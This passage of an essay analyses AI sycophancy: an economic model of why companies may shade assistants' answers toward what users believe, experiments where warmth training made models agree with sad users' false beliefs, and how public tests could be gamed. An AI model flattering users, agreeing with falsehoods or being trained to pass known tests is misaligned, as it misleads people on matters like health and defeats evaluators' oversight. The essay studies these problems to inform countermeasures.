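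If a user is equally likely to check any answer, checking reduces the assistant's exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. With the accuracy figures from Cheng and Reshidi's main illustration, the assistant reports an honest estimate 10 units from the user's belief as 18 units away if she never checks, 11.9 if she checks a quarter of answers, and 10.6 if she checks them all.

Checking can give a company a reason to make its assistant less honest if a user accepts answers that match her expectations and checks those that surprise her. A check tends to hurt a weak model even when it has been honest, because its answers are further from the truth than an expert's would be. The company can avoid some checks by moving answers towards what the user already believes.

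The next table uses invented numbers for the simplest case, in which the company advertises near-perfect accuracy. The honest estimate is 10 units from the user's belief, and its average squared error is 16. She checks 10% of answers that match her belief, and this rate rises by 4 percentage points for each unit an answer differs from it. The company wants the last column as low as possible.

| Distance of the answer from her belief | Chance that she checks | Average squared error | Chance × error |
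|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | 50% | 16 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 46% | 17 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 42% | 20 | 8.4 |

An answer moved one unit towards the user's belief does better than the honest answer, but one moved two units does not. With the one-unit move, the reduction in scrutiny outweighs the added error. If the user checked half of all answers regardless of their content, the honest answer would do best of the three.

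The reversal happens only if the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than others. In Cheng and Reshidi's illustration, the chance of a check rises quickly from zero to 25%, and the company then does best by giving sycophantic answers about 85% of the time and exaggerated ones the rest.

The model doesn't address particular uses, but it suggests that the pressure differs between them. People usually test code by running it, whether or not it looks right, so a company gains little from an assistant that agrees with them. The company is still mildly tempted to make the assistant sound more certain than it is. Medical questions are more worrying because people may check only the alarming answers. Someone who hopes her chest pain is stress may see a doctor if the assistant disagrees, and the doctor may then find that the assistant was wrong. If the assistant agrees, she may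 stay at home, and she could die if it is mistaken.

The model explains less about personal questions. A woman can't look up whether she should forgive her brother, and when users never check answers, the model predicts bold answers rather than agreeable ones. She might ask a friend about advice she dislikes, which is a weak form of surprise-based checking. But assistants probably flatter users on such questions more because people like it than because of how they check answers.

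The model also predicts that sycophancy will fade on topics where an assistant is nearly as accurate as its maker advertises. If a company advertises higher accuracy by promoting its assistant's success at math, but the assistant gets no better at tax, the company has more reason to shade its tax advice. The model is theoretical, leaves out competitors, and assumes that users know the company's policy for shading answers. A real company could reach the same result without planning it, though, if users give low ratings to the errors they catch and training makes the assistant avoid the answers they tend to check.

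If Cheng and Reshidi are right, removing thumbs-up ratings from training won't remove this incentive, and urging people to check everything will only replace flattery with exaggeration. Publishing how accurate an assistant is on each topic looks more promising, because the company's incentive depends on users not knowing that accuracy.

### Can one model be both warm and accurate?

A company that wants one assistant to serve both needs has to make it warm without making it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the journal version of their warmth experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that this was harder when users revealed something about themselves. They added a sentence about the user to each test question, such as one saying that the user felt down, and compared the warm models' error rates with those of the original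 models.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says she feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The warm models did worst when users mentioned sadness, which people who come to an assistant for comfort are likely to do. Those are also the users warm models would attract most.

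The warm models' errors rose by 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions, since the average rise was below 9 points on all four tests. Retraining alone can't explain the errors, because models trained on cold answers showed no comparable rise. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

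Kirk and colleagues' steering vector provides some independent support, because it uses a quite different method and also made a model both more affectionate and more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried simply instructing three models to be warm. The damage was smaller and less consistent, though one model still lost up to 14 points when users stated a false belief. A personality setting that only changes ChatGPT's instructions may therefore be safer than one that requires retraining, but it could still make answers less accurate.

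Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that companies could reward warmth and accuracy together during training, or train on examples of warm disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. They call it an open question whether either method would preserve both qualities. The industry's record offers some indirect encouragement. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, models became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025, while Conlon and Schwardmann, using different prompts, found no significant rise in sycophancy since 2024.

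Conlon and Schwardmann looked for evidence that people accept criticism more easily when it comes with praise, a common defence of flattery, and found none. Opposing arguments and facts did no more to change people's decisions when the chatbot had also given more supporting arguments. The finding is only a correlation, and it concerns supportive arguments rather than a kind tone, so it doesn't count against warm but honest replies. It does suggest that an assistant can criticise a plan effectively without praising it.

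### A frank tool and a flattering friend

We can also use the sisters' example to compare the possible outcomes. Their beliefs start 200 apart, and the figures for flattery are again invented.

| Where the sisters ask | Flattery they expect | Flattery they get | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank tool in a split market | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Companion app, if they discount its flattery fully | 100 | 100 | 100 |
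| Companion app, if they discount half of it | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Combined product that is honest about everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Combined product that is honest only about work | 0 | 100 | 200 |

A split market should make it easier to keep the tool honest. People who want praise can get it elsewhere, so the tool's maker loses fewer customers when the tool is frank, and can give less weight to ratings of personal conversations in training. Some pressure to flatter would remain, because personal matters come up in the middle of practical requests. Naveed and Fain's participants also preferred an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic assistant to an objective one even when discussing public policy, which is not a typical reason to download a companion.

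If the market splits between general assistants and companion apps, the worry is about the people who move to the companions. A companion app doesn't do work such as spreadsheets, where mistakes matter, and few of its customers are employers, so its maker would be under less pressure to keep it honest. The app may also earn more when lonely users can't stop talking to it. Its most attached users would no longer hear the frank remarks that a general assistant makes in passing, much as some cable viewers stopped seeing the news.

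One argument for the split is that an app that sells affection makes its purpose obvious. A woman who opens an app with "girlfriend" in its name knows roughly what she is getting, as the reader of a Republican newspaper did in 1872, and can discount what it tells her. The evidence that users do this is poor. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the warning banner didn't make people more willing to make amends. They knew about the flattery but didn't correct for it, so the row in which users discount half may be optimistic.

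### One assistant that leans towards usefulness

If one assistant handles both work and personal conversation, the best hope is that the honesty people need from it at work will carry over to the rest. The maker has one reputation to protect, and it may lose a customer who pays for much more than conversation if the assistant agrees with a false claim about a contract. A model that learns to hold its position on contracts might also do so when a user asks about her marriage.

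So far, good performance at work has been weak evidence of honesty elsewhere. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models mostly did well on standard tests, but they often agreed when a sad user said something false. Claude is a capable work tool, but Anthropic's grader found sycophancy in a quarter of its conversations about relationships.

Users' trust probably carries over from one kind of task to another more readily than an assistant's honesty does. Someone whose assistant is right about her spreadsheets every day learns to expect no flattery from it. If it then flatters her about her business, she doesn't discount the praise, and the flattery cancels all the benefit of the advice, as in the last row of the table. The same amount of flattery from an app she knew to be flattering would do less harm if she discounted even part of it. A combined product that leans towards usefulness is the best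 outcome for honesty only if its maker also tests and trains it on the conversations where customers can't check its answers.

### One assistant that leans towards pleasing

If the combined product favors pleasing users, flattery may spread from personal conversations to everything else. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer using a mixture of factual, technical, creative and advice conversations, and the models then made more mistakes about medicine and trivia. At Meta, training an assistant to attract heart reactions also lowered its helpfulness score.

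If warmer but less accurate assistants spread to business customers, developers would at least have a reason to stop trading accuracy for warmth. Suppose a warmer personality raises the error rate from 10% to 17%. Someone who asks 20 checkable questions a month would get 3.4 wrong answers on average instead of 2, and might put the difference down to bad luck. An employer who tests the assistant on 1,000 questions would find about 170 errors instead of 100, and would probably buy something else. Business customers could therefore protect consumers from a decline in accuracy that consumers wouldn't notice.

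Testing by employers stops protecting other users if a company learns to confine flattery to uses that nobody checks. It could use a plain model for code and contracts and a warmer one for personal conversations, or sell employers a version with the warmth switched off. The product would then pass every test an employer was likely to run. Flattery that spreads across many uses harms more users at first, but it is easier to catch than flattery confined to one.

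### The Model Spec and public tests

A company's own rules can cover conversations that customers can't police. OpenAI says its revised Model Spec of October 2026 is meant to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. Two of its five values bear on flattery. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". In one of the document's examples, ChatGPT can tell a user that she might later regret sending an angry email, but the decision remains hers.

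These are good instructions, but OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new document and says it is exploring other ways to train them, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, so user ratings and A/B tests, which have favoured flattery before, could have more influence on ChatGPT's manner.

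The document also covers only OpenAI's models. If the market split, the people most attached to an AI could be using apps whose makers had made no such promise. The laws on AI companions passed so far don't mention flattery.

Public tests could put pressure on every company to keep its assistant honest. Conlon and Schwardmann needed only 60 opening messages per model to compare 102 models, so anyone with a modest budget could repeat the test for each new release. A company with a frank assistant could use the results to prove its frankness, which is otherwise hard to advertise. The chatbot in the main experiment was about equally sycophantic whether or not it was told it was in a study (64.3% supporting arguments when told and 62.0% when not), so knowing about a test may not make models behave better.

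Tests have to measure the right thing. In a 2026 survey cited by Cheng and Reshidi, experts agreed that sycophancy was a serious problem but disagreed substantially about which behaviours counted. A company could also train its model to pass a well-known test and change little else. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest at least two improvements to the tests: having the simulated user say something false and having her sound upset. Testers would also need to publish results by topic, since an assistant that flatters people about their marriages could still have a good average score if it is honest about topics such as spreadsheets.
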